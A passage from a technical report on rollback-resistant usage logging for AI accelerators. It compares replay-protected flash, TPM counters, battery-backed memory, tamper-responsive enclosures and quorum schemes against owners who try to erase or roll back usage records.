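An owner can remove the flash device and solder in a new one without knowing the key. The new device has no key and its counter is at zero, like the original when it left the factory. OP-TEE's code also has a result for this case, "authentication key not programmed". If the accelerator's firmware responds by programming its key and starting a new log, the owner has erased the whole history with an inexpensive part.

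A blank flash device responds the same way whether it is the accelerator's first or a replacement, so the accelerator needs its own record that it has already been paired. One fuse is enough for this record. The factory burns it after pairing, and from then on the accelerator treats a blank device as a fault and does not compute. CRISP assumes that the first pairing is trustworthy and notes that a replacement can then be detected because it lacks the key. The SD Association's *Replay Protected Memory Block (RPMB)* likewise expects the feature mainly in products that tie specific cards to specific hosts.

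This rule makes every broken flash device an accelerator that will not start. If one device in 200 failed each year, a fleet of 100,000 accelerators would need about 500 repairs a year, and the repair procedure must not become an easy way to erase logs. Extending the fuse to a short row solves most of this. Let K be the accelerator's secret and r the number of times it has been paired. The accelerator derives the storage key

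k = KDF(K, r)

and burns one more fuse at each new pairing. Eight fuses would cover the original device and seven replacements. The verifier authorises each repair with a signed message that names the accelerator, the new value of r and the last checkpoint the verifier has seen. The owner can't reuse that message, because r has moved on, and can't return to an older flash device, because it holds a key for an earlier r. The verifier should count the time between the last known checkpoint and the repair against the owner, as with any other gap.

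### The weakness disclosed in 2020

In November 2020, Western Digital's *Replay Attack Vulnerabilities in RPMB Protocol Applications* disclosed a flaw in the RPMB protocol, now listed as CVE-2020-13799. The protocol does not fully ensure the freshness of write commands and their results. The flaw is in the standards rather than one company's product, and NIST's *CVE-2020-13799 Detail* lists all versions of eMMC, UFS and NVMe as affected.

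Hatleback (2020), in *Replay Protected Memory Block (RPMB) protocol does not adequately defend against replay*, describes the effect as a mismatch between the device's contents and the processor's record of them. The processor may register a successful write as failed, or register different data from what the device stored. The attacker can't invent content, so the device holds only data that the processor wrote. For most products this is a limited problem, and the only consequence a vendor had confirmed was denial of service. The problem is more serious for a usage log, because a rollback relies on genuine but outdated content.

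Hatleback lists physical access as the condition for an attack. Western Digital also includes systems in which an untrusted operating system relays the messages. An accelerator's owner has physical access and also controls the operating system.

Western Digital recommends changing how the processor starts up and handles errors, and Intel, Google, MediaTek, Samsung and Nvidia had each been told or had assigned their own identifiers. An accelerator can follow the same approach because RPMB's reads are fresh even when its write results are not. After each write, the accelerator reads the checkpoint back with a new nonce and continues only if the content matches. At each boot, it completes one confirmed write before starting any work, so that no unfinished command from before the restart can take effect later. By CRISP's figures, a write and a read-back take about 24 milliseconds in total, which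 is negligible if done once an hour or once a minute.

With RPMC, the accelerator should also ignore the status in a reply and read the counter instead. In Intel's specification, the authentication code on a reply covers the tag and the counter value but not the status, so the owner could alter a report of success or failure.

### Do accelerator boards carry such storage?

Public documents do not establish whether any data-centre accelerator has an RPMB device on its board. NVIDIA's *Secure Storage* describes RPMB support for the Jetson AGX Orin series, which are small computer modules for robots and other machines and have an eMMC chip. Even these modules keep protected files in the ordinary file system by default.

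SPI flash is a more likely starting point, because accelerator boards commonly use it for firmware. Suppliers sell chips that follow the industry standard for RPMC, JESD260. Winbond's *W25R-JV* comes in sizes from 64 megabits to 1 gigabit and has four counters. Winbond lists "AI server" among its target applications, but that doesn't show that anyone has put the chip on an accelerator board. Winbond's *Add Multi-layer Authentication to Existing Designs with W25R* calls the chips a drop-in replacement for standard flash, with the same pins and no hardware redesign needed.

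The claim holds for the circuit board but only partly for the processor. Intel's specification calls for changes to the flash controller as well as the flash chip, and the accelerator needs a place for the key and firmware that can use the counters. The commands are probably not hard to add, since Matti, in *RPMC feature addition for v1.5*, describes adding them to flashrom, an ordinary program for reading and writing firmware chips. On a new accelerator, most of the work would go into deriving the key inside the chip, pairing the parts in the factory and setting up a repair procedure.

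A designer who wants a protected data area as well could add a small eMMC chip. The accelerator's die doesn't need an eMMC interface, because a microcontroller on the board can relay the messages. The microcontroller doesn't have to be trusted, since authentication codes, counters and nonces protect the messages in transit. A compromised microcontroller could block or delay messages, but the accelerator would then stop.

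## TPMs and secure elements on the board

A dedicated security chip on the circuit board beside the accelerator protects a counter better than a flash device does. The usual choices are a TPM and a secure element, which is a small tamper-resistant chip with its own processor and nonvolatile memory, like the one in a bank card. These chips use older manufacturing processes that offer embedded flash, so they can store the counter even though the accelerator's own process offers none.

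These chips have more than enough memory for the checkpoints. Infineon's *OPTIGA TPM SLB 9672 TPM2.0* (2022) lists 51 kilobytes of nonvolatile memory, enough for about a thousand of the 48-byte checkpoints assumed earlier. Infineon's *OPTIGA TPM SLI 9670 TPM2.0* (2024) describes a chip for cars that has 6,962 bytes free and supports up to eight counters.

Adding a part to the board is also quicker than changing the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne (2025) estimate in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that building new security hardware into all leading accelerator designs might take one to four years. The previous generation would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to fall out of use in frontier AI development. They expect retrofitted parts to arrive sooner, but warn that these may be easier for an attacker to separate from the accelerator.

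### Counters under TPM 1.2

The Trusted Computing Group (TCG), an industry body, writes the TPM standard. Version 1.2, from 2003, requires at least four counters and a minimum rate of one increment every five seconds. That rate is ample for a usage log, since one-minute checkpoints need only a twelfth of it. Endurance is the tighter constraint, because the 100,000 writes that Parno and colleagues expected are enough only for hourly checkpoints.

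A TPM 1.2 chip may also restrict software to one of its counters between restarts. *Virtual Monotonic Counters and Count-Limited Objects* explains that the TCG expected a trusted operating system to share that counter among programs. An accelerator's owner controls the operating system, so this approach is unsuitable here. The paper's scheme shares one counter without trusting anything on the server except the TPM.

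Suppose eight accelerators share a TPM. When accelerator A saves a checkpoint, the TPM raises the shared counter, say to 500, and signs a certificate that ties the new number to A. When A restarts, the shared counter may stand at 503. The server must give A a fresh signed reading of the counter and the certificates for 500, 501, 502 and 503. A checks that none of the last three belongs to it. If A had saved a later checkpoint at 502, the owner would have to leave out that certificate to hide it, and A would notice the gap.

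The scheme requires extra writes and extra checking. Eight accelerators with hourly checkpoints would use up 100,000 writes in about 17 months. An accelerator that sat idle for a month while the other seven worked would have about 5,100 certificates to check.

TCG's *TPM Main Part 1 Design Principles* (2003) also describes an optional log of the TPM's own commands, and the log's structure would suit an accelerator. The entries go to ordinary storage. The TPM keeps a running hash of the current session's entries, usually in volatile memory, and a nonvolatile counter that goes up once per session. TCG chose this split because nonvolatile storage that withstands many writes is easier to build for a counter than for a hash.

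TCG points out that someone could cut off the end of a session without leaving a trace. Each session therefore has to end with a closing record, and the TPM signs the counter and the hash together. If the closing record is missing, an auditor has to assume anything could have happened after the last entry.

An accelerator could open and close one such session an hour, logging any number of entries for a single counter update. The verifier would treat a session with no closing record as unexplained use. The standard requires the audit counter to last seven years or a million sessions, whichever comes first, which is enough for a session every four minutes. The TPM's built-in log could not do this alone, because the TPM's owner chooses which commands the log covers and can change them at any time.

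### Counters under TPM 2.0

TPM 2.0 makes it much simpler for several accelerators to share one TPM. The number of counters on Infineon's SLB 9672 depends only on the available memory, so eight accelerators could each have their own.

In TCG's *Trusted Platform Module Library Part 1* (2019), each counter has 64 bits, so it will never run out in practice. Software can delete a counter, but the first increment of a new one with the same name must produce a value above any that the old one reached, so an owner can't lower the count by deleting and recreating the counter.

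A TPM 2.0 chip can also store the log's hash. One type of memory slot replaces its content v with H(v ‖ d) whenever software supplies data d, the same formula the log's hash chain uses. The stored hash identifies the exact log, while a counter gives only the log's position. Unlike a counter, though, the slot can be returned to an old value. If someone deletes and recreates it, it starts again from zero, and anyone with permission to write to it could then feed in the old entries until it held an old hash. To prevent this, the accelerator's maker would have to set a policy under which only the accelerator's key can authorise a write.

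If the power fails while the TPM is writing to a counter, the standard doesn't require the value to survive, and the TPM should afterwards report that the counter no longer exists. The owner controls the power, so they could cause this on purpose. However, the interrupted write must not damage any other counter. An accelerator can therefore use two counters and increment them in turn. A power cut then destroys at most one, and the other still gives the log's position to within one checkpoint.

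### Orderly counters

TPM 2.0 has "orderly" counters for values that change often. The TPM keeps an orderly counter in RAM and copies it to nonvolatile memory only at a clean shutdown or when the counter's lowest N bits roll over to zero. The TPM's maker chooses N, from 1 to 32. A header file in iPXE, an open-source network boot program, sets N to 8, so the TPM writes once every 256 increments.

Suppose the nonvolatile copy holds 512 and the working copy has reached 600 when the power fails. At the next start, the TPM takes the saved 512, sets its lowest eight bits to 1, which gives 767, and continues from there. The counter skips some numbers but does not go backwards, because it could not have passed 767 without triggering another write.

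Because of the jump, an orderly counter can't reliably identify the latest log. After the restart, the accelerator reads 767 and can't determine whether the last genuine checkpoint was number 550, 600 or 700. With hourly checkpoints, an owner could remove more than ten days of log this way.

An orderly counter is much better at keeping a total. If the accelerator increments it at the start of each minute of work, the value after a crash is never below the true usage, so the TPM counts usage in advance with no extra mechanism. A clean shutdown preserves the exact value, so a cloud provider that restarts its chips twice a day adds no extra usage to the total. The table assumes five years of continuous work.

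| Bits kept in working memory (N) | Nonvolatile writes from rollovers | Largest jump after a power cut |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 164,250 | 15 minutes |
| 8 | 10,266 | 4 hours 15 minutes |
| 12 | 642 | 68 hours 15 minutes |

With eight bits and one unplanned power cut a year, the total would overstate five years of use by at most about 21 hours, or 0.05 percent. An owner who tried to wear out the memory with repeated power cuts would increase the total, because each cut followed by a little work causes one write and adds about 256 minutes. After 100,000 writes, the added time would be nearly ten times the hours in five years.

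### A protected exchange at restart

Whichever chip holds the counter, the accelerator has to know that a reading is genuine and current. Suppose the accelerator saved checkpoint 812, raised an ordinary external counter to 812 and then lost power. When it restarts, it sends the security chip a new nonce r with a request to read the counter. The chip returns the value c with the code

HMAC(k, r ‖ c)

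where k is the pairing key, a secret that only these two chips share. The accelerator computes the same code from its own copy of k. If the codes match, the answer came from the paired chip after this restart.

The accelerator then reads its log from disk, recomputes the hash chain, checks its own signature and compares the number of the last checkpoint with c. If both are 812, it starts work. If the log ends at 813, the power failed after the accelerator saved the log but before it raised the counter, so it raises the counter to 813 and continues. If the log ends at 811 or earlier, the accelerator rejects it as stale.

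Each increment during operation follows the same pattern, with a new nonce and an authenticated confirmation. CRISP reports that a TPM write and read together take about 40 milliseconds.

A TPM can also sign its response with a private key, as in the model Sarmenta and colleagues use. The accelerator then needs only the matching public key, and an owner who extracted that key could not forge the TPM's signature. But the owner could make the TPM increment the counter by posing as the accelerator. This would make the latest log look stale, though it would not let an old log pass as current. The accelerator should therefore authorise every increment with its own key.

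### The exposed bus and the swapped chip

The owner can reach the traces between the two chips and can record, alter, delay or block the messages on them. The nonce lets the accelerator detect replayed messages and the authentication code lets it detect altered ones, provided it rejects every unprotected answer.

The owner can also reset the security chip while the accelerator keeps running. This makes an orderly counter jump, while an ordinary counter keeps its value. An accelerator that finds an unexpected jump should treat it like a power cut and leave the charge in place.

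A replacement chip is a more serious threat. A new TPM of the same model has a valid certificate from its maker, and the owner could raise its counter to the number an old log requires. The accelerator therefore has to recognise one particular chip rather than accept any chip with a valid certificate. It can store a hash of that chip's public key in its fuses, or derive k from a secret already there. According to Edgeless Systems, a confidential-computing software company, every H100 leaves production with its own private key in fuses. A designer might be able to base the pairing on such a secret without using many more fuses.

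A device or program that imitates the original chip fails the same test unless the owner has obtained the key. The owner could try to extract the key from either chip in a laboratory, though a protective enclosure would make both chips harder to reach. Stealing the key from the factory might be cheaper.

### Custody of the pairing key

If a factory computer generates the pairing key k and writes it into both chips, anyone who can copy that computer's records can copy k. With a stolen list of these keys, the owner of any listed accelerator could emulate its security chip without a laboratory.

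It is better for each chip to generate its own key pair and for the factory to exchange only the public keys. Both chips can then compute k with a standard key-agreement method, and k never exists outside them. The factory must then lock the pairing with a fuse, as with replay-protected flash.

The verifier must still trust whoever assembles the boards. An assembler working with the owner could pair accelerators with emulated security chips from the start. Similarly, Petrie and Aarne note that retrofitted hardware may need additional supply-chain security because someone could divert accelerators before the part is installed. The accelerator should require a certificate from the security chip's maker before pairing, and the verifier should receive a list of the pairs.

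### When the counter is missing

No authentication method can make a disconnected chip respond. Sarmenta and colleagues consider this a minor problem in many applications. In their example of an offline payment system, a user who destroys the counter can no longer spend the balance it protects, so the user gains nothing. With a usage log, the user has an incentive to destroy the counter, and the same is true in the Qualcomm and Broadcom designs.

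The accelerator must therefore never rely on its log alone. Otherwise, the owner could cut one trace and restore old copies of the log for the rest of the chip's life. If all its counters have disappeared, the accelerator must also never create a new one on its own. The response should depend on the fault, because most faults can also have an innocent cause.

| What the accelerator finds | Possible innocent cause | Suitable response |
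|---|---|---|
| A request to try again later | The TPM is limiting writes to reduce wear | Retry until a fixed deadline, then stop computing |
| No answer | A dead chip or a broken trace | Do not compute; ask the verifier for permission to restart |
| An answer with a wrong code | Interference, or an unapproved repair | Retry, then refuse to compute until the verifier approves a new pairing |
| One of two counters gone | A power cut during a write | Use the other and recreate the missing one |
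| A counter well ahead of the log | A failed disk | Record the gap permanently and charge the owner for it |

The deadline in the first row, like the time limit for flash writes, has to apply during operation as well as at boot. To get permission to restart, the accelerator can use Petrie's fallback and ask the regulator, including random data in each request so that the owner cannot reuse an old permission.

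An accelerator that refuses to compute without its counter will sometimes stop working for honest owners, because security chips fail. If one chip in a thousand failed each year, a fleet of 100,000 accelerators would have 100 failures a year. A designer could reduce this problem by adding a few emergency fuses. The accelerator would burn one to work for up to 24 hours without its counter, and the verifier would count each burned fuse as 24 hours of unexplained use. Eight fuses would give an operator time to arrange repairs and would limit an abusive owner to eight days of such use over the accelerator's life.

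### Security chips already in use

The CEC, described in the product brief that Petrie quotes, is a security chip that NVIDIA already places beside the GPU. It is an external root of trust, according to a reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing*. The CEC authenticates and loads the firmware of the Foundation Security Processor, which then checks that firmware again with its own boot code.

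An H100 board thus already has the parts that would be hardest to add later: a place for the chip, a link to the GPU's security hardware and a boot process that depends on both. However, these sources describe firmware protection, and the lowest permitted firmware version changes only occasionally. For example, according to NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, NVIDIA does not support downgrading from firmware 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier for users of the Secure AI feature on HGX Hopper systems. A usage log would need a counter that increases every hour, as well as authenticated messages while the GPU is working.

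Later boards may not all have the same chip. A glossary in NVIDIA's networking documentation lists both an external root of trust (eRoT) and an internal one (iRoT). Moving the firmware check onto the die would remove an exposed link, but could also remove the chip with the rewritable memory. Regulators who want to build on the external chip should therefore ask NVIDIA which products have one and how much of its memory is free.

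Apple's phones use something closer to the protected exchange. According to the company's *Apple Platform Security* guide, the Secure Enclave, an isolated area of the main processor, communicates with a separate chip called the Secure Storage Component through an encrypted and authenticated protocol. The separate chip has its own unique key, unchangeable startup code and sensors that detect physical tampering.

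The second generation, in devices from autumn 2020, adds counter lockboxes to limit guesses at the user's passcode. Each lockbox holds an 8-bit counter, an 8-bit limit, a random value and a number for checking the passcode. The chip raises the counter before it checks a guess, so someone who cuts the power after a wrong guess has still used up an attempt. A correct guess resets the counter to zero, which would make it unsuitable for protecting a usage log. But Apple has shown that a maker can pair an advanced processor with an external counter in a mass-market product.

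Google's Titan, a root-of-trust chip for the company's servers, comes closest in purpose. In its 2017 article *Titan in depth*, Google says the chip has embedded flash and can link each audit log message to the next value of a monotonic counter and then sign the log. This is meant to reveal any alteration or deletion, even by an insider with full control of the server's software. Google designed Titan for its own protection, so a verifier who distrusted Google would need independent evidence about Titan's firmware, its keys and its link to each accelerator.

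### Firmware TPMs

A firmware TPM is a program that runs in an isolated area of the main processor and accepts the same commands as a discrete TPM, which is a separate chip. The firmware TPM has no nonvolatile memory of its own, so it usually stores its counters and keys in the flash chip that holds the rest of the board's firmware.

This brings back the original problem, because the owner can restore an old copy of the flash chip's contents. The TPM 2.0 standard permits external storage, but TCG requires encryption, integrity checks and rollback protection for everything in it. TCG expects many makers to keep the underlying secret in fuses. A fixed secret is enough for the encryption and integrity checks but not for rollback protection, because an old copy still passes checks made with the same secret.

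A firmware TPM therefore needs a changing value that the owner can't roll back, such as a count kept in fuses or in replay-protected flash. If the board already has such flash, the accelerator can use it directly and leave out the TPM program, which would only add code for an attacker to exploit. A buyer who specifies "TPM 2.0" without asking for a discrete chip may get either a discrete or a firmware TPM, so a rule for accelerators should state where the counter is physically stored.

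## Batteries and tamper response instead of nonvolatile memory

An accelerator can keep its latest checkpoint without nonvolatile memory if a small part of the chip never loses power. That part stores the log's position and latest hash in a few hundred volatile memory cells, which a battery powers while the rest of the machine is off. When main power returns, the accelerator compares the log on disk with the stored values and rejects an older copy. The accelerator never goes through the blank restart that the two-run argument depends on.

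The cells can be registers or static memory (SRAM), which every leading-edge process offers. An SRAM cell holds a bit in two circuits that keep each other in their current state. Writing to the cell doesn't wear it out, so the accelerator could save a checkpoint every second for decades. The cell loses its bit when the power goes off and settles into a more or less random state at the next start.

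Memoir's faster version also relied on backup power, but only long enough to save a summary at shutdown. A battery that replaces nonvolatile memory has to last through the whole outage, which could be months if the accelerator is stored in a warehouse.

### Why the owner can erase the state but not restore it

Suppose the battery-backed memory cells hold checkpoint 812 and the owner wants to go back to checkpoint 700. The owner can easily put the old log on the disk, but the accelerator will reject it because the cells still hold 812. Disconnecting the battery erases 812 but doesn't replace it with 700, because the battery wire carries only power and only the accelerator's logging circuit can write to the cells.

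The accelerator also has to recognise that the cells have lost their content. The 48-byte checkpoint assumed for on-die memory includes an eight-byte code for this purpose. Random bits would match the code about once in 18 billion billion attempts. A new chip's cells also hold random bits, so the accelerator should burn one fuse when it starts its first log. If it later finds the fuse burned and the code wrong, it has lost its state.

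The accelerator can't determine why its battery-backed memory lost its contents, because a flat battery and a cut wire leave the same random bits. As with a replaced flash device, it can burn another fuse each time the verifier lets it resume and include the number of burned fuses in every checkpoint, so that a log from before the loss can't pass as one from after it.

Chilled SRAM, however, can keep its content for a while without power. This could help a thief read a secret key, but it would not help an owner roll back the log, because any content that survives is still the latest checkpoint.

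If the memory cells are on the accelerator's own die, this design needs no protective enclosure or secure link. Only the battery connection is exposed, and interfering with it can only destroy the state. Among designs without nonvolatile memory, this one is the simplest to build into a new chip.

The main technical doubt is leakage, the small current that transistors on advanced processes let through even when idle. A coin cell that stores 1,000 milliampere-hours, about what the larger ones hold, can supply an average of 11.4 microamperes for ten years. Even at 10 nanoamperes per bit, a deliberately high assumption, the memory cells holding the 384-bit checkpoint would draw 3.8 microamperes, leaving 7.6 for the circuits that regulate and monitor the voltage. The battery supplies current only while the accelerator is off and therefore cool, when leakage is lowest. If the current were still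 too high, the designer could build the memory cells from the larger I/O transistors, which leak less.

### Hardware security modules

For decades, banks have kept their most valuable keys in battery-backed memory inside hardware security modules (HSMs). These are small computers in sealed cases that carry out cryptographic operations without releasing the keys. An attacker may have physical access to the module, much as an accelerator's owner has to the accelerator.

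The US government's standard for such modules, FIPS 140, has four levels. Level 1 requires no special physical protection. Level 2 requires seals or coatings that show signs of tampering. At Level 3, the module must also erase its unprotected keys when somebody opens a cover. At Level 4, it must detect penetration from any direction and protect itself against abnormal voltage and temperature.

The IBM 4769, a Level 4 module on a plug-in card, leaves the factory with a certified device key in battery-backed memory. The card uses this key to prove that it is genuine and has not been tampered with. If a sensor fires or the battery power is lost, the card loses the key. IBM (2021) warns in the installation manual that the card then never works again, even if the cause was an accident.

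The protection also has to work during shipping. IBM states in the data sheet for the newer 4770 that the protection is in place "from the time of manufacture". The company ships the card in an insulated box with gel packs, because temperatures below −34 °C or above 60 °C in transit can set off the sensors.

Two coin cells power the 4769's protected memory. The card warns its operator when the voltage falls below 2.75 volts and treats the batteries as dead below 2.0 volts. To replace them, a technician connects a USB cable that supplies power during the swap. Neither IBM document gives the batteries' life in years, but Thales' *Hardware Reference* gives an expected ten years for the battery in one Thales HSM and says the battery should outlast the normal life of the card. Analog Devices' *Lithium Coin-Cell Batteries* (2002) also gives ten years without system power as the typical specification.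 Ten years is twice the reference accelerator's working life.

The protected memory that holds an HSM's secrets could also hold a log's latest hash. An accelerator doesn't have to follow IBM's rule that losing battery power permanently disables the device. It can keep its signing key in fuses and only the latest hash in battery-backed memory. If the battery dies, the log will have a gap, but the accelerator can still prove its identity when it requests the verifier's permission to continue.

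Level 4 devices are rare. Petrie and Aarne counted four on sale in 2025, from IBM and Private Machines. They found no public report of a successful attack on any of them, although researchers had broken an older IBM model. *Certificate #4558* from NIST, the US standards agency, rates the 4770 at Level 4 but had a sunset date of 21 September 2026. That was the general end date for certificates under FIPS 140-2, the older edition of the standard, so it does not indicate a flaw in the card. A regulator writing a rule now should refer to FIPS 140-3.

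### FlexHEG's enclosure around the whole accelerator

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a similar enclosure for AI chips, called FlexHEG. Each sealed enclosure would hold an AI chip, its memory, and a "guarantee processor" that observes the data and instructions going in and out. If anyone tampered with the enclosure, the AI chip and the guarantee processor would erase their secrets, including the private key for signing claims about the chip's use. The enclosure could also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing many tiny fuses.

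Petrie and Aarne describe several ways to detect a breach. A long, folded conductor can run through the walls of the enclosure, and cutting or moving it changes its capacitance. A conductive mesh can reveal a breach through a change in its resistance. The enclosure can also send radio waves through its interior and check whether the reflections have changed, though researchers had tested a prototype only against metal probes. Other sensors would detect lasers, radiation, voltage glitches and sudden changes in temperature.

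The main benefit of such an enclosure for a usage log is that it makes ordinary flash memory safe to use. An owner would have to open the enclosure to write an old checkpoint back to the flash chip. Opening it would erase the signing key, so no verifier would accept the restored log. The checkpoint no longer needs a battery, but the sensors do, because the owner could otherwise open the enclosure while the power was off.

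The battery itself then becomes a target. O'Gara and colleagues suggest layers of batteries, with a large outer one that technicians can replace and a smaller one inside the enclosure. Removing the outer battery starts a delay long enough for maintenance. If nobody restores the power in that time, the inner battery triggers the tamper response. Capacitors could power a final response if the inner battery drains faster than expected.

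How much protection the enclosure must provide depends on whether the goal is to prove past use or guarantee future use. Petrie and Aarne argue that proving past use takes only a tamper-evident enclosure, which shows an inspector whether somebody has opened it, as long as nobody could open many without being noticed. Guarantees about future use require the accelerator to disable itself before an attacker can get around the controls. A usage log records past use, so if inspectors can visit the site, seals and cameras may be enough without the sensors or their battery. If inspectors can't visit, the accelerator has to respond to tampering by itself. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator regularly send an "all OK" signal, so that a missing signal prompts an investigation.

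Petrie and Aarne also think nation states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, at an unknown cost per device. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) likewise says there is limited evidence that tamper-proofing works in practice. An enclosure is therefore easier to justify against a company that fears discovery than against a government unconcerned about it.

### The last write before the power fails

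If an enclosure contains protected flash, a capacitor can replace the battery for the checkpoint itself. O'Gara and colleagues suggest such a capacitor for their usage counter but don't estimate the energy needed for the last write, which is very small.

Assume that writing one page of a small flash chip takes 3 milliseconds at 25 milliamperes and 3.3 volts. That uses 0.25 millijoules. A controller that draws 100 milliwatts for 5 milliseconds adds 0.5 millijoules. If voltage conversion wastes a quarter of the stored energy, the capacitor has to supply about 1 millijoule. The energy available from a capacitor is

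E = ½C(V₁² − V₂²)

where C is its capacitance, V₁ the voltage at the start and V₂ the lowest voltage at which the circuit still works. With 5 volts at the start and 3.5 at the end, 1 millijoule takes about 160 microfarads. A common 470-microfarad capacitor would supply three times the energy needed.

The estimate holds only if the logging circuit has its own power supply. Petrie and Aarne put the heat output of Nvidia's B200 at 1,200 watts. Keeping a whole chip running at that power for 5 milliseconds would take 6 joules, which is 6,000 times as much energy, and would require a capacitor of nearly one farad.

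The flash page must also be blank when main power fails. Erasing a block can take 400 milliseconds, which at the same current would use 33 millijoules in the flash chip alone, so the accelerator should erase the next page while it still has main power.

If the server's disk loses power before it receives the newest log entries, the protected hash will cover entries that no longer exist anywhere. A flash page usually holds 256 bytes and the checkpoint needs 48, so the accelerator can use the remaining 208 for a compact copy of the latest entries.

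An owner could remove or damage a capacitor outside the enclosure, and even a protected one loses capacity with age. The accelerator should measure the capacitor at every boot and stay disabled if its capacity is too low. If the last write fails anyway, the flash still holds the previous hourly checkpoint. O'Gara and colleagues propose adding time to the total at boot, which can account for the missing hour.

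### Keys derived from the enclosure

Some enclosures protect a secret without a battery. They use a physical unclonable function (PUF), a circuit that turns tiny manufacturing differences into a number that nobody can reproduce in another device. Here the differences are in the enclosure's conductive mesh. No two meshes have exactly the same electrical properties, so each enclosure gives a different set of measurements.

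Each time the device starts, it measures the mesh, corrects small errors caused by noise or temperature, and derives a key. It uses this key to decrypt its other secrets, such as its log-signing key. While the power is off, the derived key doesn't exist anywhere in digital form. If somebody drills through the enclosure, the measurements change and the device can no longer derive the key. O'Gara and colleagues cite a 2018 design by Immler and others that works this way, and recommend more research on this approach because it avoids the complications of batteries.

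An intact enclosure yields the same key at every start, so the key alone cannot show that a log is current. An old log on the owner's disk passes the same checks as the latest one, as it does with a firmware TPM's fixed secret.

The enclosure can still prevent rollback if the flash chip holding the latest checkpoint is inside it. To restore an old checkpoint, the owner would have to break through the mesh, and the accelerator could then no longer recover its signing key. This combination needs no battery, either for the checkpoint or for protection in storage. It would suit accelerators well if someone could build such an enclosure that also lets enough heat out.

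Petrie and Aarne also point out that deriving the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop an attack on a running device, so the enclosure needs active sensors while the power is on. O'Gara and colleagues propose that the circuit that derives the key then switch to monitoring. Petrie and Aarne's other concern is that the key has to travel through wires and registers inside the device, where laboratory equipment might read it. The designer has to place these parts where nobody can reach them without first destroying the mesh.

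### Heat and repair

IBM's 4770 uses at most 23.44 watts. A B200 gives off about 51 times as much heat, all of which has to leave the enclosure. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* lists cooling and the high-bandwidth cables between chips as difficulties, because both have to cross the protected boundary.

Petrie and Aarne suggest several ways to cool a chip inside a tamper-detecting enclosure. The enclosure wall could run between the chip and its cooler, but it would have to be very thin and conduct heat very well. With air cooling, the air could pass through a metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path for a tool, while radio sensors check the foam's shape. With liquid cooling, the pipes could pass through the wall, or a closed loop inside could transfer its heat to a second loop outside. None of these designs has the track record of IBM's sealed cards.

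A larger enclosure requires less engineering because it could be a standard server tray or a whole rack, but it makes repairs harder. Ideally, nobody would open an enclosure after the factory closes it. If 5 percent of accelerators failed each year, a sealed rack of 72 would have only a 2.5 percent chance of getting through a year without a failure. To have 72 still working after five years, the operator would have to start with about 93. Petrie and Aarne mention this kind of over-provisioning and note that it suits some network layouts better than others. In Google's layout, for example, a single failed chip disrupts the routes between the rest.

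Rollback protection alone doesn't justify enclosing the whole accelerator. The designer can enclose only a small security chip and its memory, which makes cooling easy and lets technicians replace the accelerator's other parts. Messages between that chip and the accelerator need the same nonces and authentication codes as with any external security chip. Enclosing the whole accelerator makes sense if the verifier also needs to protect the meter, the signing key and the accelerator's firmware from physical attack.

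### False alarms and flat batteries

A sensor that erases keys will sometimes erase them when no one has tampered with the device. Thales' *Replacing the Luna PCIe HSM 7 Battery* warns that static electricity from handling can, in rare cases, trigger a tamper event and delete everything in the module. IBM told technicians not to lay its older 4764 card on any conductive surface, because a short circuit in the battery wiring would lower the voltage and permanently disable the card.

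Such accidents are tolerable for a bank with a few modules and backups of its keys, but they would be frequent in a fleet of 100,000 accelerators. Suppose each enclosure has ten sensors, any of which can trigger the response, and each sensor gives one false alarm every 10,000 years. The fleet would still have about 100 false alarms a year. If every alarm permanently disabled an accelerator, at an assumed price of $30,000 each, the loss would be $3 million a year. A cooling failure could be far worse, because it might trip the temperature sensors in a whole hall at once.

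Requiring two sensors to agree would remove most false alarms, but an attacker would then have to fool fewer sensors. For this reason, Petrie and Aarne prefer sensors that can each trigger the response independently. A better compromise is to match the response to the evidence. The accelerator could erase its key when the mesh breaks, but only stop and record the event when the temperature is too high. Some Thales modules let the owner choose whether a tamper event destroys the stored keys. On an accelerator, the manufacturer or the verifier would have to make that choice.

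Batteries run down fastest in idle accelerators, because a machine in service uses wall power while a spare on a shelf always depends on its battery. The ten-year estimate covers only the memory cells. If the sensors and their circuits raised the total current to 50 microamperes, the same 1,000-milliampere-hour battery would last 2.3 years, less than the life of many spares. Replacing the battery also risks losing the protected state. Thales' *Replacing the Luna PCIe HSM Battery* describes a temporary battery that has to supply power during the swap, much like IBM's USB cable. If one replacement in a thousand failed, a fleet of 100,000 would lose the protected state of 100 accelerators in each round of battery changes.

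Battery-backed cells without sensors largely avoid this problem. A spare that has never run has no log to lose, so its battery can safely die before the accelerator burns its first fuse, provided a technician fits a fresh one at installation. Before storing a used accelerator, its operator should give the verifier a final checkpoint, so that the verifier still has proof of where the log ended if the battery dies.

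## Quorums of other machines

An accelerator doesn't need its own protected memory if other machines store its latest checkpoint. After a power cut, the accelerator requests the checkpoint from them and rejects any log that doesn't contain it. In terms of the two-run argument, the chip now receives different messages after the restart in an honest run than in a rollback. No single machine has to be reliable, because the accelerator needs responses only from a quorum, the minimum set of machines that must respond before a value counts as current.

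Most research on this method concerns trusted execution environments (TEEs), which are isolated areas of a processor. The machine's operator cannot read or change a program while it runs in a TEE, but the program has to save its state on the operator's disk. Like a restarted accelerator, a restarted program cannot tell on its own whether the saved state it receives is the latest.

### The trouble with SGX's own counters

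*ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) argues that a single platform cannot prevent rollback efficiently, but that several processors can by assisting each other. The paper supports the first claim with measurements of the counters in Intel's SGX, which are slower than RPMB and wear out far sooner. A program that updated its counter every 250 milliseconds, the longest update time measured, would use up the counter's 1.05 million writes in about three days.

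They also found that reinstalling Intel's platform software or removing the motherboard battery deleted every SGX counter on the machine. SGX kept the counters outside the processor, in the flash chip that holds the startup firmware. According to Intel's *Unable to find Alternatives to Monotonic Counter Application Programming Interfaces*, the company later removed the counter service from all Linux platforms, and some cloud providers use a TPM instead.

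An accelerator can use a group without any new part on the die, in the package or on the board. It needs only a protected key, a source of random numbers and a network connection. This is a better reason to use a group than speed or wear, because even the counters above could handle hourly checkpoints.

### How ROTE saves and recovers a counter

ROTE runs a small helper program, called a rollback enclave, on every machine in the group. Each enclave keeps a table of the whole group's counters.

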